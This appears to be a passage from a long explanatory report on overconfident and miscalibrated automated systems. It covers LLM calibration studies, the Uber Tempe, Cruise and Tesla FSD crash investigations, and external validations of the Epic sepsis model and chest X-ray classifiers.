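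They argue, citing earlier research, that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before developers train them to follow instructions and give answers that people like. That training damages calibration even when accuracy improves. Most benchmarks make this worse by giving zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A blind guess on a four-option question scores 0.25 points on average, so a developer who trains for the highest score will get a model that guesses.

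Tests of stated confidence in 2025 found large errors. *VMMU* (2025), a set of questions in Vietnamese that combine text and images, gave these results in a single run:

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 48.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 33.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 76.1% | 28.5 points |
| o3 | 56.7% | 17.7 points |

o3 was the best calibrated model and the only one that reasoned step by step before answering. One reasoning model is too few to show that reasoning was the cause, and developers have since released newer models. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) also found that models which reason about images were better calibrated than other models that accept images, most of which had an ECE above 0.25 in most settings.

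Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that longer reasoning can make a model more overconfident. Their plausible explanation is that a model writes each word based on the words before it, so if it starts with a wrong idea, the later text tends to support that idea and make it sound better founded. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, 47 trick questions with four different instructions about how much to reason.

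Their results mostly show the opposite. With no reasoning, the model was right 46% of the time, and its average confidence was 49 points higher. With the most reasoning, it was right 74% of the time, and the gap was about 25 points. Accuracy fell from 73% with brief reasoning to 65% with a medium amount, but with only 40 to 50 usable responses for each instruction, that is about four answers. They also report ECEs between 0.015 and 0.104, which cannot be right if these cover the same responses, because the ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

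Only 42% of responses were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath warn that the model may have been more likely to give an unusable response when it was unsure. They tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. Longer reasoning probably reduces overconfidence without removing it, but one small model and 47 questions are too little evidence to rely on heavily.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding and ordering a product online. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes agents as systematically overconfident, citing earlier research. One possible reason is that small chances of failure add up over many steps. If a task takes ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the whole task has about a 60% chance. An agent that reports 95% at every step is calibrated about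 the steps, but anyone who reads that figure as the chance of finishing the task will be far too optimistic. Agents can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, which improves the odds.

An agent may also be sure of its next action and still have misunderstood the request. Matsnev gives the example of "find me a shirt", with no colour or size. The agent should ask the user a question only if the request is unclear, but a single confidence score can't distinguish an unclear request from a difficult search.

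### When one part hides its doubt from the next

Many automated systems consist of modules that pass results along a chain. In a car, one module might identify objects, another predict their paths and a third plan the route. If a module passes on only its best guess, the next one has to treat that guess as certain.

Suppose a camera module calculates a 98% chance that the road is clear and a 2% chance that someone is on it, and that these figures are perfectly calibrated. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, as assumed earlier, the car should brake at any risk above about 0.1%. But the module sends the planner only the label "clear", so the car drives on. Better calibration of the module would not help, because the 2% risk is dropped after the module calculates it.

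The same thing can happen in a hospital. An image reader may give pneumonia a 55% chance but write only "pneumonia" in the record, and a risk score may later count it as an established diagnosis. In trading, a model may forecast a 1% gain, with a likely range from a 4% loss to a 6% gain, but pass only "+1%" to the module that sizes the order. The order will then be too large, as with the Kelly stake.

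Matsnev's experiments give a rough measure of how much this loss affects performance. He compared his own agent design with two others on simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately left unclear, using five language models. One of the other agents states its confidence at each step but keeps no record of it for later steps. The other differs only in keeping the record. The score combined how often an agent's questions to the user were justified with how many of the unclear tasks it caught. His design scored 73% higher than the agent without a record and 36% higher than the agent with one. If those percentages compare average scores, keeping the record by itself improved the score by about 27%.

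Engineers have reasons to forward only a model's best guess. Ten objects with three possible labels each give 59,049 combinations, and a car's planner has a fraction of a second to choose a path. It can save time by considering only the most likely combinations, but when missing a hazard would do far more harm than a false alarm, the car may need to act on a possibility with a 2% chance.

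## How did overconfidence contribute to crashes of automated vehicles?

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a chain of modules of this kind. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists their outputs moment by moment, in unusual detail for a crash report, but it gives only labels and predicted paths, with no probabilities. The public records on a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and on nine crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, contain even less about the software's confidence.

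### Tempe: each new label erased the past

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The label supplied a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. But whenever the label changed, the software dropped the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal. The software predicted that they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were already in the car's way.

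The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at night but under street lights. The system recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
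| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

These changing labels showed that the object's identity was uncertain, but the software's forecasts did not reflect that uncertainty. When the software could not identify the object, it predicted that the object would not move at all. The object's earlier positions would have been useful even with the wrong label, because they would have shown it moving across the road towards the car's lane.

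There was still time to brake in response to the uncertainty. When the software first classified the object as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the collision point. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 5 metres per second squared, below the software's limit of 7, would have been just enough to stop the car in time.

The software also did not properly allow for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continuously labelled them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled this woman as one. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross this way, because its operator training covered it, operators told investigators that they routinely saw such crossings, and the test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

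### Why the engineers suppressed braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the unknown object. By 1.2 seconds, the object was fully in the way and the car no longer had room to steer around it. The software classed this as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a crash would require braking harder or more abruptly than its normal limits allowed.

The car then held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", so that the software could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. No alert sounded when that second began. When it ended, the software determined that even the hardest braking it could use would not prevent the crash. In that case the design called only for a gradual slowdown and an audible alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the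 car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's reason for the pause was concern about false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a hazard that did not exist. The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. NTSB does not say how many of those, if any, followed needless braking.

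A higher braking threshold would have filtered out the weaker alarms. The pause before braking instead delayed the response to every alarm, real or false, including the most urgent.

Even so, the pause probably did less harm than the bad predictions before it. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, it would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These are rough estimates from the recorded speeds, and they ignore any delay in the brakes.

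The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the pause with a rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, because braking can make such a crash less severe. Uber later dropped both the pause and the rule. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence of how the change would have worked at 45 mph.

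### What else failed in Tempe

The Volvo that Uber had modified had its own warning and emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and prevented the crash. These results are probably optimistic, because each company was testing its own product and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. They still suggest that the technology to avoid this crash existed and some of it was already in the car.

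NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer in the car could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also noted that the pedestrian was crossing illegally and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her judgement.

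Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. It rarely used the camera inside the car to check on operators, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever reviewed this operator's footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Uber therefore had evidence that its operators were an unreliable backup, but it still designed its emergency response to depend on them.

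### San Francisco: a frontal impact recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then dragged her about 20 feet.

A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) includes two reports that the company commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the crash and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its report has long redactions.

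The Cruise car's software had correctly identified both the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planning module checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's own path, not what might happen if they hit each other. The car began braking only 0.25 seconds before it reached her, and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

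Exponent says the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, and Exponent also says that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. These statements are hard to reconcile, though the redacted pages may contain an explanation. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says instead that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact.

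Exponent argues more convincingly that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It allows two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over a second more for braking. By that standard, the one-second pause in Tempe was too short for any operator to react if they first noticed the danger when the pause began.

The software was more clearly at fault for what followed the first impact. It determined where a collision had occurred from the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying in the road, and just before impact the car's lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

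That mattered because the software treated a side impact as less serious than a frontal one. After a frontal impact with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. After a side impact, it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car set off again and reached 7.7 mph.

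The system had several signs that something was wrong:

- It lost and regained track of the woman in the second after the Nissan hit her.
- The anti-lock brakes activated as the left front wheel ran over her.
- A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.
- The traction control activated 3.8 seconds after the impact, because her body was resisting the car's movement.

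None of these signs stopped the car. It finally stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

Exponent does not report what probability the software assigned to a side impact, or whether it calculated one. But moving the car required great confidence that nobody was under it. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane while someone checks, the car should have moved only if the chance of a person underneath was below about 0.1%. A collision with an object that the software had been losing track of a second earlier could not justify that much confidence. Cruise's software had shown the same weakness in the bus crash just over six months before, when it acted on an unconfirmed estimate of something its sensors could not see.

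Cruise's software responded to every object that was not a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian, so uncertainty about what the car had hit was not the problem. That precaution was sensible, but Cruise had no similar one for uncertainty about the location of the impact.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* proposes that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it can move. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the car had stopped for less than a tenth of a second, which gave them no chance to prevent it. Waiting would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a trivial bump, but that is minor compared with the injury it could prevent.

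### The cost of the incomplete disclosure

The woman survived with severe injuries. The reports do not separate the injuries caused by the Nissan, the first impact with the Cruise car and the dragging, so it is uncertain how much harm the wrong decision to pull over caused. The cost to Cruise came largely from its actions after the crash.

By the morning after the crash, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew before that day's meetings with officials. Quinn Emanuel found that the company planned to play a 45-second video of the crash in those meetings and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended before the dragging.

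On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel called the order the result of a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators. The firm said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, but it had not interviewed the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence an investigation.

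Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in penalties, a small amount for a company of its size. This consisted of $500,000 in the criminal case, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. All three penalties concerned its reporting of the crash rather than the driving.

The suspension was far more expensive because it ended the San Francisco service, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations elsewhere and cut its workforce. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash and the loss of trust clearly hurt Cruise, but it would be wrong to count the whole investment as a loss caused by one software error. The effects of the car's driving also can't be cleanly separated from those of Cruise's disclosure,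 because the Department of Motor Vehicles also gave the safety of the cars as a reason for the suspension.

### Tesla: warnings that came late or not at all

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. This arrangement depends on the driver knowing when the system is performing poorly.

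In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. Glare, fog and airborne dust can impair a camera's view. As part of the change, Tesla introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. This is a form of uncertainty reporting already in use on public roads. If it fails, the car drives on as if the view were clear, and the driver may take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong.

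NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each of the reviewed crashes that NHTSA learned of through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

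The software that looks for vehicles and the software that judges visibility may have failed together because both rely on the same cameras. A condition that hides a car could also confuse the visibility check. A separate sensor such as radar would provide independent evidence, though it would also produce its own errors. NHTSA has asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

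The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also says that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or which cars had it.

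On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis will focus on whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek, it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the earlier stage, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. Electrek adds that this stage typically comes before a recall. It does not always lead to one, and NHTSA still refers to an "alleged defect".

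NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests the kind of evidence missing from the Tempe and San Francisco records. Tesla must state the confidence value at which each alert appears, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. It must also count the system's correct detections, misses and false alarms. With those figures, the agency could begin to measure whether the system is overconfident instead of inferring it from crashes.

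In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable in 2024 by changing the colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. The reason is not public, but it may have been false alarms, as it was for Uber. Drivers soon learn to ignore an alarm that keeps sounding for nothing. But a silent yellow message is easy to miss when they are not looking at the screen. NHTSA separately asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed hazards.

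In its letter, NHTSA also lists 15 of Tesla's public statements and asks whether each one is accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A driver who believed Musk's statement would have little reason to take over when fog appeared, especially if the car gave no warning.

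Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the March upgrade of the probe, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The record of Tesla's position therefore consists mainly of its technical analysis and its insistence on supervision. The July letter set a deadline of 12 August 2026 for Tesla's answers, which Tesla could ask to extend. One question in the letter was whether Tesla plans a recall for any of its changes to the system and, if not, why not.

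The nine crashes do not show how often the warning fails, because the public record has no count of the times when the system warned the driver in time and the driver took over. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes in a uniform way.

### How common are such crashes?

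These cases show how overconfident software can cause harm, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous automated cars are on average. The San Francisco crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. A rate estimated from one event is very imprecise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one such injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

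Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has enough mileage for a better estimate. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These differences are too large to dismiss as chance, but the researchers work for Waymo, and their results depend on how they estimated the human rates. For example, police records miss many minor crashes of the kind that robotaxi companies must report.

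The comparison is much weaker for deaths. American roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over the distance Waymo studied. The results also apply only to Waymo's software in the cities and weather where it operated, not to Uber's 2018 prototype, Cruise or a Tesla whose driver is supposed to be supervising.

Cars with a low average crash rate can also repeat the same error in one situation, as Waymo's did when they drove past stopped school buses. Crash rates combine every cause, from a sensor fault to another driver's mistake, and the published comparisons do not separate out crashes in which the information available to the software gave reason to doubt its conclusions.

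## How do miscalibrated risk scores and image readers mislead hospitals?

Crash investigators rarely see a car's confidence scores, but hospitals usually store their risk scores with each patient's outcome, so researchers can check the scores against tens of thousands of cases. They have repeatedly checked the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from Epic Systems, whose electronic health records software many American hospitals use.

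Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids can save the patient, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model uses logistic regression to turn vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and other facts in the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100.

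The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. They also note that the model gives each patient a single score with no indication of its uncertainty. An alert then reduces that score to a yes or no.

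### One thousand hospital stays

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with the outcomes of 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The table gives results for a threshold of 6, with some counts calculated from the paper's totals.

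| | Stays in the study | Per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, with an alert | 843 | 22 |
| Sepsis, no alert | 1,709 | 44 |
| No sepsis, but an alert | 6,128 | 159 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 29,775 | 774 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, but only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The lack of an alert gave doctors little reason for reassurance, because patients without one still had a 5.4% risk of sepsis, compared with an average of 6.6%.

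Many of the 843 patients were already getting treatment. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about five per 1,000 hospital stays. Staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find each of these patients.

Wong, Otles and colleagues also judged the model to be poorly calibrated, based on plots of predicted against observed risk. Their headline numbers do not show whether the predicted risks were too high or too low.

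### Epic's objection and the dispute over definitions

Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to Epic, their low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

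The objection about the threshold is fair for the false alarms, but the choice of 6 cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers every possible threshold. In another evaluation, reported by EHRIntelligence, higher thresholds reduced false alarms but led to more missed cases and later detection.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic trained its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing habits vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. His team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores generated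 after a clinician had intervened.

Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. But a hospital buys this kind of tool to get a warning before its doctors notice the problem, so the Michigan test is closer to what the hospital needs to know.

### When a score is worse than no score

Epic is right that each hospital has to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Net benefit is a way to do this with a single number:

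$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of sepsis cases flagged, FP the number of false alarms and t the hospital's decision threshold. If t is 10%, the last fraction is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching one case. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and a threshold of 10%. Sixty of the patients have a 20% risk of sepsis, 240 have a 5% risk and 700 have a 1% risk. The table compares three scores that rank these patients in the same order.

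| Stated risks | Cases caught | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 20%, 5%, 1% | 12 | 48 | +6.7 |
| 2.5 times too high: 50%, 12.5%, 2.5% | 24 | 276 | −6.7 |
| 2.5 times too low: 8%, 2%, 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score that overstates risk catches twice as many cases as the correct one, but it does more harm than good by the hospital's own standard because it also flags the 240 patients with a 5% risk. The score that understates risk neither helps nor harms if the hospital would otherwise have flagged nobody. If the hospital would otherwise have treated everyone, understating risk would be the dangerous error, because it would lead the hospital to withhold treatment.

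An alert has a positive net benefit only if the share of alerts that are correct is higher than t, the lowest risk at which the hospital would act. In the Michigan data, 12% of alerts were correct. A hospital willing to act on a 6% risk would have gained the equivalent of about 12 cases caught per 1,000 stays. A hospital that required a risk of at least 15% before sending a doctor would have lost the equivalent of six cases per 1,000 stays, so it would have done better without the alert.

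Even this overstates the model's benefit, because it includes patients whom doctors were already treating. If we count only the 183 additional patients, the alert is worthwhile only for a hospital that would accept more than 33 false alarms to find each one.

### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Kamran and colleagues examined timing more closely in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They recorded when doctors first ordered a treatment or test that suggested they suspected sepsis, such as antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They then measured the model's performance with three cut-off points for the scores.

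| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the doctors' first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The sepsis model looks good when all its scores are included, but it ranked patients slightly worse than chance when only the scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis were used. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed an order reflecting that suspicion before the patient met the formal criteria.

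One likely reason is that the model uses antibiotics as an input. When a doctor prescribes them for suspected sepsis, the score rises, and the model seems to have predicted sepsis that the doctor already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage. But the record also contains less information early in a stay, which makes any prediction harder. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the earlier cut-off, a smaller drop than the Epic model's, so both effects probably contribute.

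*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) found that the model's median warning time was zero minutes at two county emergency departments in Houston.

### Why the same model works better in some hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the large variation in results between sites.

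According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A higher rate of sepsis does not by itself lower the AUC. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, which would make the model least reliable in the hospitals that see the most sepsis.

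### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Counting only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis lowered the new version's range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90.

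This is a real improvement, but the study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out any cases they never treated. The alerts were also live, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. The sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests this effect was small.

False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

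Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because these early scores vary too much. This is a simple, sensible form of deferral, but at Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could give a usable score.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system without showing staff the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used to train the model but fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Some of the model's apparent skill may therefore still come from doctors' own suspicion of sepsis.

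They also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the definition of sepsis. That is large compared with the 1.2% of patients who had sepsis under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure. Understated risks cannot add more than that share to the error, so at least four-fifths of the 0.07 must come from overstated risks. A hospital that took these scores as percentages would be in the situation shown in the second row of the net benefit table.

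The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count them. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays in the Boston area, without retraining it locally. They found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one when they counted each patient once, using the highest score. Assessing the predictions hour by hour lowered the AUC to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts to 24 for every correct one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences as alerts arrive.

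Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful. Wong, Currey and colleagues still recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they accept that it cannot make alerts more accurate.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

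Models that read medical images can also rely on something other than the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on X-rays from two sources. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. The model had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

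A network trained to identify the source of an image was right more than 99.9% of the time. Scanners, image processing and the metal markers that technicians place in the frame all differ between hospitals. Pneumonia rates differ so much between the Mount Sinai and NIH images that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of about 0.86.

This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the disease. Zech and colleagues tested for it by making pneumonia ten times as common in the training images from one source as in those from the other. The model then did better on images from those two sources, but not on images from Indiana.

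The study measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, so any effect of the shortcut on stated probabilities is an inference. If a model treats the look of a Mount Sinai image as evidence of pneumonia, it will probably overstate the risk for healthy patients at any hospital whose images look similar. A test on more Mount Sinai images would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut still works there.

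DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found the same weakness in models for detecting COVID-19, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Commercial products can also perform poorly on difficult cases. In 2023, Plesner and colleagues tested four of them on chest X-rays from 2,040 patients in Denmark. For airspace disease, which includes pneumonia, the tools correctly cleared 85% to 96% of unaffected patients whose X-rays showed at most one abnormality, but only 27% to 69% of those with four or more. As with the sepsis model, errors were concentrated among sicker patients.

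### How much harm is on record?

None of these studies documents a patient injured by a wrong score or image reading. The harm is inferred from counts of missed cases and false alarms, which are weaker evidence than they appear. The model gave no alert for 1,709 sepsis cases at Michigan, but doctors may have recognised many of them unaided. In the later Michigan study, 94% of the sepsis cases had at least one order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis.

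Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. That figure cannot be used to estimate deaths from the model's missed cases, because none of the validation studies measured how many hours of treatment delay resulted from the missing alerts. Kamran and colleagues describe unnecessary antibiotics and attention diverted from other patients as possible rather than observed harms. In the Mass General Brigham and Boston-area tests, staff never saw the scores, so the errors could not have affected anyone's care.

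The evidence of benefit is also limited. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the first version did not speed up antibiotics for patients with sepsis. But in a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, published by Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw sepsis alerts.

The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety, because few people were looking for them. If a patient dies of sepsis after a low score, the death looks like any other sepsis death unless someone checks what the score was and whether the doctors relied on it.

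## How often are medical chatbots confident and wrong?

The Epic Sepsis Model gives every patient a number that researchers can compare with the outcome. A medical chatbot, which runs on a language model, usually answers in prose without a probability. Researchers first have to extract a confidence estimate from it, and different methods can give different figures for the same answer.

### Three ways to get a confidence

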